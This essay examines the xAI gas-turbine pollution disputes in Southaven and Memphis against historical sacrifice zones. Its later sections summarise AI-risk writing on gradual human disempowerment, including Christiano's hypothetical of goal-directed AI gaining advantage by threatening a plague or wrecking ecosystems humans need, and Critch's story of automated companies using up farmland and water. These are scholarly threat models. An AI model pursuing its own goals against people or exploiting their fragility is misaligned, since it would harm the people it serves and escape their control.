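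In Reserve, Louisiana, the case against Denka ended when a new administration dropped it. The same administration has been unable to drop the NAACP's case because the case belongs to the NAACP. But the right to sue may not be secure. Other companies have also argued that only the executive branch can enforce federal law. The Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases in 2025, according to the local news site Our Tupelo, but it could take one later.

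xAI's best defense is that it relied on what the state told it. It seems unfair to fine a company heavily for following a regulator's advice, though this defense is much weaker for turbines that kept running after the EPA's ruling. The court hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10. The NAACP could therefore win a judgment about the months without permits while the plant's neighbors continue to live beside it.

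### What the neighbors breathe and hear

Burning gas in a turbine produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The nearest homes mentioned are half a mile from the plant, and an elementary school is a mile away. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its figures are for potential rather than measured emissions, but they cover only the 27 turbines in the complaint.

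Measurements of the air are scarcer, and the best-known ones come from Memphis. Tests that the city commissioned near the first Colossus in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight, often some distance downwind. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the data center had risen by 79 percent. However, a peak may last only a short time, and a satellite measures the gas through a whole column of air rather than at the height where people breathe. Neither the city's tests nor the satellite data show how many people became ill.

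National estimates sound more alarming. Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues calculated in 2024 that pollution linked to US data centers could cause about 1,300 early deaths in 2030. Most of that pollution would come from power plants serving the grid and would spread across the country. The estimate depends on how much electricity data centers use and how utilities generate it. If it is roughly right, data centers could do substantial harm in total without any one neighborhood suffering as Minamata did.

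Noise is the complaint that Southaven residents can most easily connect to the plant. They blame the noise for migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights, according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). In a separate class action, residents say it affects more than 10,000 people, NewsRadio 104.9 WBUV's *Mississippi Residents Sue SpaceX, xAI Over Power Plant Noise* (2026) reports. They may still need an epidemiologist to prove that the noise caused a particular person's migraines.

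The mayor advised unhappy homeowners to "consider selling". But residents say the noise from the company's turbines has lowered the value of their homes, so anyone who sold would bear that loss. By contrast, Shell offered to buy the homes of residents in Diamond, in Norco.

### Why a fine might not stop the turbines

The NAACP is asking for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $100 million a month, if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, and less than $4 million a month if it counted the whole plant as one.

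Waiting for a permit would have been expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026. If the site's equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $600 million every month, whether or not anyone is using it. The 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, a little over a third of what the site would probably need at full load, including cooling. Leaving that share of the site idle would waste roughly $220 million a month, more than twice the largest fine.

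This calculation is rough, because Colossus 2 was much smaller when the first turbines arrived and xAI might have found another source of power. But courts also rarely impose the maximum penalty, so the company could reasonably have expected to profit from running the turbines first and arguing its case later. A fine, like the damages the Ducktown smelters paid, would be much easier to absorb than an order to stop.

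The same figures complicate the idea that residents do better when pollution is cheap to control. Power plants commonly remove most of the nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust by adding ammonia and passing the mixture over a catalyst. That equipment would presumably cost very little compared with $35.8 billion of computers. Following the rules would mainly have delayed xAI, and a company racing its competitors may value a few months more than the price of an acid plant.

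### Jobs and taxes

Officials in both states have an economic argument for the data centers that is worth considering. Memphis had been trying to attract large employers for years, and an empty factory brought in little revenue. The city has set aside a quarter of xAI's city property taxes for neighborhoods within five miles, which is more than most residents of Louisiana's corridor ever got. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a $20 billion data center in Mississippi, where Governor Tate Reeves promised hundreds of permanent jobs.

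Those are few jobs for the money. If "hundreds" means 500, the investment is $40 million per job, about five times the figure for Formosa's proposed plastics complex. Mississippi also offered the company generous tax exemptions, so the public gains less than the $20 billion figure might suggest.

As in Louisiana, few residents therefore depend on the company for wages, so they are free to oppose it but can't threaten to strike. But the officials who approve the turbines have a lot to lose if the company goes elsewhere, and the federal government now says it needs the computers for defense.

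### Towns that refused before construction

Residents elsewhere have stopped data centers before they were built. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of US projects that opponents blocked and $46 billion that they delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The company sells intelligence about risks to the AI industry, so it has some incentive to make opposition look formidable. Together, the projects are worth less than two sites the size of Colossus 2, and most were only delayed.

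A blocked project can also come back. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data center called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed less water. The residents seem to have improved the project, but they did not stop it.

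*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and voted to limit data centers in 40 of them. Voters had also opposed data centers in all six measures decided earlier that year. Montminy works for a lobbying firm, which gains if companies think they need help with local politics, but the count of measures came from Ballotpedia, an election reference site, and anyone can check the results.

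A "yes" vote meant limiting data centers in 28 of the 41 measures and allowing or supporting them in the other 13. To produce such a lopsided result, voters had to say yes in some towns and no in others, so they weren't simply rejecting whatever measure they were given.

The measures vary widely in strength, though. Of the 50 that Ballotpedia found for the whole year, 24 were bans or moratoriums, and some of the moratoriums last only 180 days. Ten were advisory. Nine concerned a specific project, and these are probably the best evidence that residents can stop something a developer wants, because a ban doesn't affect the industry if no developer had considered building in that town.

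### Richer, better organized or earlier?

Some of the towns that voted against data centers were surely richer than Boxtown, but the ballot results don't show whether wealth helped, because 46 of 47 votes went the same way, leaving almost no difference in outcomes to explain. The places with measures included both Granville, a comfortable college town in Ohio, and Venice Township, a much poorer area of Illinois across the river from St. Louis. Wealth may still affect which towns developers choose.

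Organization clearly mattered. In a September count, citizens had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by petition, which takes people willing to collect signatures in person. This is easier in a town than in a state. Supporters of a constitutional ban on large data centers in Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, although voters in many Ohio towns had local measures.

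Boxtown offers a more useful comparison, because the same neighborhood faced both a proposed pipeline and a data center that was running within months. Residents had no more money during the first dispute than during the second, and many of the same people led both campaigns. They stopped the pipeline, which they had time to organize against before construction. Southaven also suggests that timing matters more than wealth, since it is a fairly prosperous suburb and has so far failed to remove the turbines. Early opposition also succeeds more often in the conflict databases. But xAI was much more determined than the pipeline company, which faced a weak oil market, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

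Neither Tennessee nor Mississippi had a data center measure on the ballot in 2026. Such measures usually restrict new permits, zoning or particular proposals, so one would have done little about turbines that were already running.

### What the congressional elections showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters linked to data centers. A smelter's smoke gave a few thousand neighbors a reason to complain, but a rise in electricity prices can give one to a whole state, including people who live too far from a data center to hear its turbines.

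Observers disagree about how many votes this changed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centers helped shape key races. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) cites victories by Democrats who promised to rein the industry in. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. Hashim's view seems more likely, because Democrats won almost everywhere, including many places where data centers were not the main issue. The ballot measures are much better evidence of what people think about data centers, because they dealt with no other issue.

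The results could still matter a great deal to the industry. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of US data center capacity. The bank made that forecast the morning after an election, and a short moratorium would only delay construction. Musk remarked that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Other companies might look for a friendlier county, as Shintech did in Louisiana.

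Even so, voters have shown more power over data centers than the residents of most sacrifice zones had over their polluters. They could act before construction, they outnumbered the local people who stood to gain, and officials had to consider their votes. Southaven's residents can vote too, but they are a small share of the state's voters, and the state's leaders want the plant.

### Are these places sacrifice zones?

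Under the working test, a place is a sacrifice zone only if the harm is severe, those in charge knew about it, and they still kept up output. Southaven meets the last two conditions. The state and the company knew about the turbines and the complaints, and the number of turbines more than tripled in a year. The harm shown so far doesn't look severe enough to meet the first condition.

| Place | Pollution or harm |
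|---|---|
| Ducktown, 1908 | 513 tons of sulfur dioxide a day |
| Minamata and Niigata, by 2011 | 2,273 certified patients, and several tens of thousands of other people with similar symptoms |
| La Oroya, 2005 | Too much lead in the blood of 99.9 percent of the young children tested in the old quarter |
| Taranto, over thirteen years | About 30 deaths a year attributed to industrial emissions |
| Southaven, 2026 | Lost sleep and migraines that residents blame on noise, and potential emissions of about 5 tons of nitrogen oxides a day from 27 turbines |

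Ducktown's smelters released about a hundred times as much by weight, though the comparison is inexact because sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides are different gases. Doubling the Southaven figure to allow for the additional turbines would still leave Ducktown's about fifty times as large. Months of lost sleep can ruin a person's life at home, and a court may well find that the noise is a nuisance, but this harm is much smaller than mercury poisoning or a generation of children with lead in their blood.

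However, the Southaven plant has only been running since 2025, and asthma or cancer could take years to appear in health records. Minamata's officials also had no count of victims when they ignored the first warnings. Good monitors around the school and the nearest homes would cost almost nothing compared with the turbines, and would show within a year or so whether the air is as bad as the NAACP fears.

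Southwest Memphis better fits the term "sacrifice zone." Before Colossus arrived, its residents already faced a high estimated cancer risk from older industry, though an estimated risk is weaker evidence than blood tests or counted deaths. A regulator who considers only the newest turbines will underestimate the pollution that people in Boxtown breathe, much as Louisiana did with Formosa.

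## Whether the precedent holds for humans in a machine-centered economy

Mississippi let xAI run turbines near the homes of people the company hardly needed. But the state still needed other workers and taxpayers, and xAI still had human owners. Several writers on AI risk argue that if governments and companies needed almost nobody, people could lose control of their land, air and water even without a machine revolt. The history of sacrifice zones partly tests that argument.

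### A rival that doesn't need clean air

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagined AI systems with goals of their own controlling 1 percent of the world's resources while people control the other 99 percent. One might hope that people would also keep 99 percent of the influence over the long-term future. The argument is that if people were divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group could do whatever the AI does equally well, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

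Whether the precedent holds depends on the assumption that, for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. If the AI gets rich by building factories, people can have their own AI build the same factories and keep the profits themselves. They can decide later how to use the influence this gives them, which matters because they don't yet know what they will want.

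Christiano thinks the assumption is only approximately true but close enough to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might not be able to build AI that pursues their goals. The fourth, human fragility, is the one relevant to pollution. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or by "trashing natural ecosystems that humans rely on". People can't use this strategy against the AI, because it doesn't need the ecosystems.

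Christiano's example involves damage used as a weapon, but the same asymmetry could arise when the damage is a by-product, as it was in most sacrifice zones. A company that has to keep the air breathable pays a cost that a competitor indifferent to people can avoid.

Christiano adds that machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be more of a liability than people's dependence on nature. He also argues that a large majority doesn't have to copy a harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it. That second protection is strong when people hold 99 percent of the resources, but it would disappear if their share fell far enough. In Christiano's example, an AI that spends everything it has on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of what they have, might turn its 1 percent into about 10 percent. A majority could respond by taxing those who save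 the most, but only if it noticed the problem.

He also mentions an extreme remedy, putting people in cold storage and reviving them later, though he thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary. Like a buyout of residents, but for the whole species, cold storage would end people's exposure without repairing their surroundings.

### When institutions stop needing people

Christiano's example begins with AI that already has its own goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI ever tried to take it. On this account, economies and governments have served people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials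 sometimes refuse to carry out orders.

If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept relying on people would lose business, and countries that did so would fall behind their rivals. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would no longer need its citizens, so by Tilly's theory of why rulers make concessions, it would have less reason to educate them or listen to them.

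Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. Only the worse outcome resembles a sacrifice zone.

In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If that is right, workers would have the most bargaining power while they were doing well and had little reason to use it. This timing would be unfortunate, because opposition to polluting plants tends to do better when it starts early.

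*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) supports a similar argument with evidence from countries that live on oil and minerals. It starts from the premise that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people make them money or can threaten their hold on power. Oil can remove the first reason. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and child mortality there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

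The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear a revolt. Norway, a third case, was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. So people in a country that doesn't need their taxes can still do well if they can threaten the ruler or already control the government. Drago and Laine expect the threat of revolt to weaken when governments have AI surveillance and armed drones, which leaves democratic institutions as the more promising protection.

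These comparisons are better evidence than speculation about the future, but oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and protect the rulers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society that could do without human work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that this literature portrays people as too passive. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different laws and institutions.

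The history of pollution partly supports Jedlička. People resisted in nearly every sacrifice zone, often for decades, so a decline without a fight seems unlikely. But resistance usually failed to stop the harm, at least for many years. Jedlička shows that forecasts of this decline should include conflict, but he doesn't show that people would win.

### Obedient machines in a competitive economy

People might be safe in a machine-centered economy if AI did what they asked. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* separates work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard don't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their concern for their children. In the same way, people could still direct the machines that replaced them. Carlsmith thinks that human labor will eventually be uncompetitive almost everywhere, but that human values might remain competitive.

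Carlsmith's main worry is that competitors with "locust-like" values, meaning a desire only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, could have an advantage. Someone who wants to use a forest for anything else can't copy a rival who would burn it for a small gain in speed. Needing to protect "frail biological humans" could also be a disadvantage. The usual solution to a wasteful race is an agreement to slow down, but a competitor with locust-like values has no reason to sign one. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, and he worries that whoever enforced them could become a tyrant.

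For pollution, that choice seems less stark. Environmental laws already limit competition by forbidding the cheaper, dirtier process, and countries have enforced them without becoming dictatorships. They are hard to enforce against a company that can move abroad or a government that needs the output.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this might go wrong in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies automate their management and then their engineering, and begin trading mostly with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods. Countries that regulate the companies strictly fall behind, so they relax their rules. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland,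 drinking water and oxygen.

If companies obeyed human shareholders, those shareholders would have an incentive to protect the air they breathe, but externalities would weaken that incentive. A shareholder receives a large part of the profit from one company's pollution and suffers only a tiny part of the damage. Every shareholder in the world might prefer a law that restrained all companies, while none wanted their own company to be the only one that held back.

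*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) adds that some people would accept the result. Critch puts the chance of humanity gradually handing the Earth over to AI and dying out through pollution, resource depletion or war at about 50 percent. This personal forecast assumes that 1 to 10 percent of people would tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans. A reader who commented on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, another posting of the essay, doubted that this process would be what killed people, because technology advanced enough to push everyone out of the economy could probably kill them much faster, by accident or on purpose. A slow death by pollution therefore requires machines that can run the economy without people but are never used to attack or protect them.

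### The comparisons these writers make

None of these writers appears to compare humanity's position with a sacrifice zone. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans with citizens in oil states, Indigenous cultures within modern countries, and cattle on an industrial farm. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws its comparison from the British colonization of Australia, and Jedlička draws his from the machine-breakers. Critch comes closest, because he expects people to die from pollution and depleted resources that nobody intended as an attack.

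Sacrifice zones can add to these comparisons because they are cases of the specific harm Critch fears. Residents in different places also had different protections, so we can ask which ones helped. An economy indifferent to people would be more like a smelter, whose owners usually didn't care who lived nearby, than like the British colonists, who wanted the land itself.

### Whether people could buy clean surroundings

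Suppose keeping people's surroundings fit to live in costs a share *c* of everything the economy produces, and people receive a share *s* of its income. If nobody else has to pay, people can pay for this only if *s* is greater than *c*. In practice *s* would have to be somewhat higher, because people also have to buy food.

Today, *s* is essentially 100 percent. Wages go to people, and so does nearly all the rest, because people own the companies directly or through funds and governments. No good estimate of *c* exists for a machine-centered economy, so the figures below are invented.

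| Situation | Yearly output | Cost of clean surroundings | *c* | *s* | People's income | Can people afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economy like today's | $100 trillion | $2 trillion | 2% | 100% | $100 trillion | Yes |
| Output grows a hundredfold, cost stays the same | $10,000 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.02% | 1% | $100 trillion | Yes, easily |
| Output and cost both grow a hundredfold | $10,000 trillion | $200 trillion | 2% | 1% | $100 trillion | No |
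| The same, but people own many of the machines | $10,000 trillion | $200 trillion | 2% | 40% | $4,000 trillion | Yes |

People have the same income in the second and third rows, so the difference comes from whether the cost of staying healthy rises with output. It might not rise much if machines worked far from where people lived. But twice as many furnaces usually need twice as many filters, and filters don't catch waste heat. Competition for land makes the problem worse, because people could be outbid even if their income hadn't fallen. If somebody would pay $1 billion a year to fill a valley with data centers, people who want to keep the valley for themselves have to give up that billion, even if every machine would be perfectly clean.

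Ownership matters because losing wages doesn't by itself reduce *s*. If people own all the machines, their share stays at 100 percent, but the money goes to owners instead of workers. The share would fall only if AI systems owned property, or if companies kept reinvesting their profits until human owners had no real control over the companies.

The average can also hide how unevenly income is distributed. Suppose people receive 10 percent of income and *c* is 2 percent, but a few thousand families receive nearly all of that 10 percent. Those families could pay to clean the air over a whole continent, but it would be much cheaper to put filters in their own houses. Clean outdoor air is a public good, so each family would also prefer the others to pay for it.

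An enforceable right matters more the less people own, because residents who hold one don't have to outbid anyone, as in Coase's bargaining. People could then breathe safely even if *s* were zero, as long as the economy could bear the cost and somebody enforced the right.

### Cheaper abatement

Of the five conditions that might help residents, AI seems most likely to help with cheap abatement. Machines that can do the work of engineers should find cleaner processes and make cheaper filters. Better chemistry might also turn more kinds of waste into income, as the acid plants did at Ducktown.

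But owners often put off remedies they can afford, and some of the Chinese factories had even switched theirs off. At Southaven, the wait for a permit was probably the expensive part. If companies in an AI economy grew much faster than companies do now, each month of delay would cost them more, so they might consider a remedy too slow to install even if it became cheaper to build.

### Rights when nobody needs the people who hold them

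Legal rights have sometimes protected people with little economic leverage, such as the Utah farmers and residents of the neighborhoods that the US Clean Air Act helped. People would therefore not automatically lose their rights if they lost their economic value.

Governments might stop enforcing those rights or override them, as Italy did at Taranto and the US Justice Department tried to do at Southaven. A government that got most of its revenue and its defenses from AI would have stronger reasons to do the same. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil. A steady rise in the corporate tax share toward Saudi Arabia's oil share would be an early warning. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions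 under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI could draft and interpret laws until people couldn't follow them without a machine's help. But most people already need a lawyer to challenge an air permit, and a cheap AI lawyer might make such challenges easier. The effect on residents depends on whether the AI works for them, the company or the court.

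Pollution law doesn't judge companies by their effect on consumers, as American antitrust law does. The farmers around Ducktown didn't have to show that copper was overpriced, and a court could order a plant to clean up even if it gave its products away. So Critch's story is weaker where it suggests, based on antitrust law, that people could hardly prove harm in court against companies selling them cheap goods.

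The companies and their owners would presumably also want courts that protected their property. This might help preserve the legal system as a whole, but not necessarily the parts that protect health. The recent exemptions for American chemical plants, for example, didn't weaken anyone's property rights.

### Losing leverage but not dependence

People would mostly stop being indispensable, because the scenario assumes that machines do the work. This may matter less for pollution than expected. Workers whom polluters needed, such as those in La Oroya, usually got wages instead of clean air. The people of Diamond got their buyout even though Shell hardly needed them.

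But these cases all happened in countries whose governments needed people in general, even if a particular company didn't need its neighbors. The Chinese regulators who responded to public complaints were worried about unrest. We can't infer from these cases what officials would do if they had no reason to fear protests and didn't need anyone's taxes, so this is probably the weakest part of the analogy.

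People could still depend on AI companies for income if they lived on payments that governments funded by taxing those companies. They would then have a reason to protect the companies, as Taranto's steelworkers had a reason to protect the furnaces, but unlike the steelworkers, they couldn't go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Jedlička expects people whose income comes from the industry to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the people who need them.

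Unlike workers who depend on one plant for their jobs, though, people who receive a universal payment could oppose a data center in their town and still get the same check. They would be freer than the smelter workers of La Oroya to fight a particular project, but less willing to restrict the industry as a whole.

### Who could take the residents' side

In a machine-centered economy, countries that had adopted AI more slowly or regulated it more strictly might at first play the part that Georgia played for the farmers near Ducktown. Jedlička's argument about uneven adoption makes this plausible. But they would have to stay powerful to be useful allies, and if strict countries fell far behind, their objections would count for less each year.

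Critch hopes that hospitals, farms, schools and entertainment companies would lobby to keep people healthy, because they make money only if there are people to serve. Pittsburgh's employers once wanted cleaner air for a similar reason. But these industries' revenue would depend on how much people could spend. If people's share of income fell to 1 percent, these industries would be a small lobby compared with the companies that served machines.

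AI could be the most powerful ally. A system that really acted for its users could monitor the air, negotiate for them and keep their share of the economy from shrinking. Christiano's argument relies on allies of this kind. The AI researcher Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, objected that an AI that respects people's short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes, and may lose to a rival that doesn't have to. Christiano replied that the wishes he had in mind included staying in control of what one owns. Even so, engineers would have to build the AI's loyalty to residents, which was not true of any earlier ally.

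### Better proof of harm

AI should make proof of harm much easier to collect. It could read thousands of sensors, trace a plume to its source and compare medical records across a region. A good model with access to Chisso's records might have identified the mercury at Minamata in days rather than years.

This would help most where people didn't know about the harm or honestly disagreed about its cause. But better proof wouldn't have solved the larger problem at Minamata, where officials knew enough to act years before the discharge ended. Companies could also use AI to produce more alternative explanations, like the theory that amines had caused the disease, and to spread them more convincingly.

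AI could also make complaints take almost no effort to write. The public posts in China probably worked because they showed officials that people were angry enough to protest, and complaints would no longer show that if a machine could write a million of them overnight. Officials might then give more weight to signals that are harder to fake, such as street protests or votes, but only if they still had reason to care about either.

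### When everyone is a resident

The residents of sacrifice zones were usually a small group, and many other people gained from their loss. If machines damaged the air of the whole planet, the harmed group would include nearly every voter. The machines' owners would breathe the same air, which would give the people harmed a large advantage that Ducktown Sulphur's neighbors lacked, because that company's directors were in London, away from the smoke.

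Wealthy owners could protect themselves for a while with sealed buildings, as rich families have always been able to move upwind. But they would still need food, staff or machines they trusted, and somewhere pleasant to go outside, so most of them are unlikely to be indifferent to the pollution. People who accept humanity's replacement are more worrying, because exposure to the pollution might not change their minds.

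But global harm would also remove protections that residents have had. A family could leave Norco, and a court in Washington could rule on smoke in Tennessee that didn't affect it. Nobody could move away from a ruined atmosphere, and no outside government could help. People could also use what they had learned from earlier disasters. Japan identified the disease in Niigata quickly because it had already occurred in Minamata, but after a global disaster there would be nowhere else to apply the lesson.

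The harm also might not begin everywhere at once. Suppose that each expansion of the machine economy ruins the surroundings of a different 1 percent of the population and makes everyone else slightly richer. If people vote only on their own interests, each expansion wins by 99 to 1, even after many others have gone ahead. After 51 rounds, a majority of people have been harmed and could vote to stop, provided that their votes still counted and the damage wasn't already too great to reverse.
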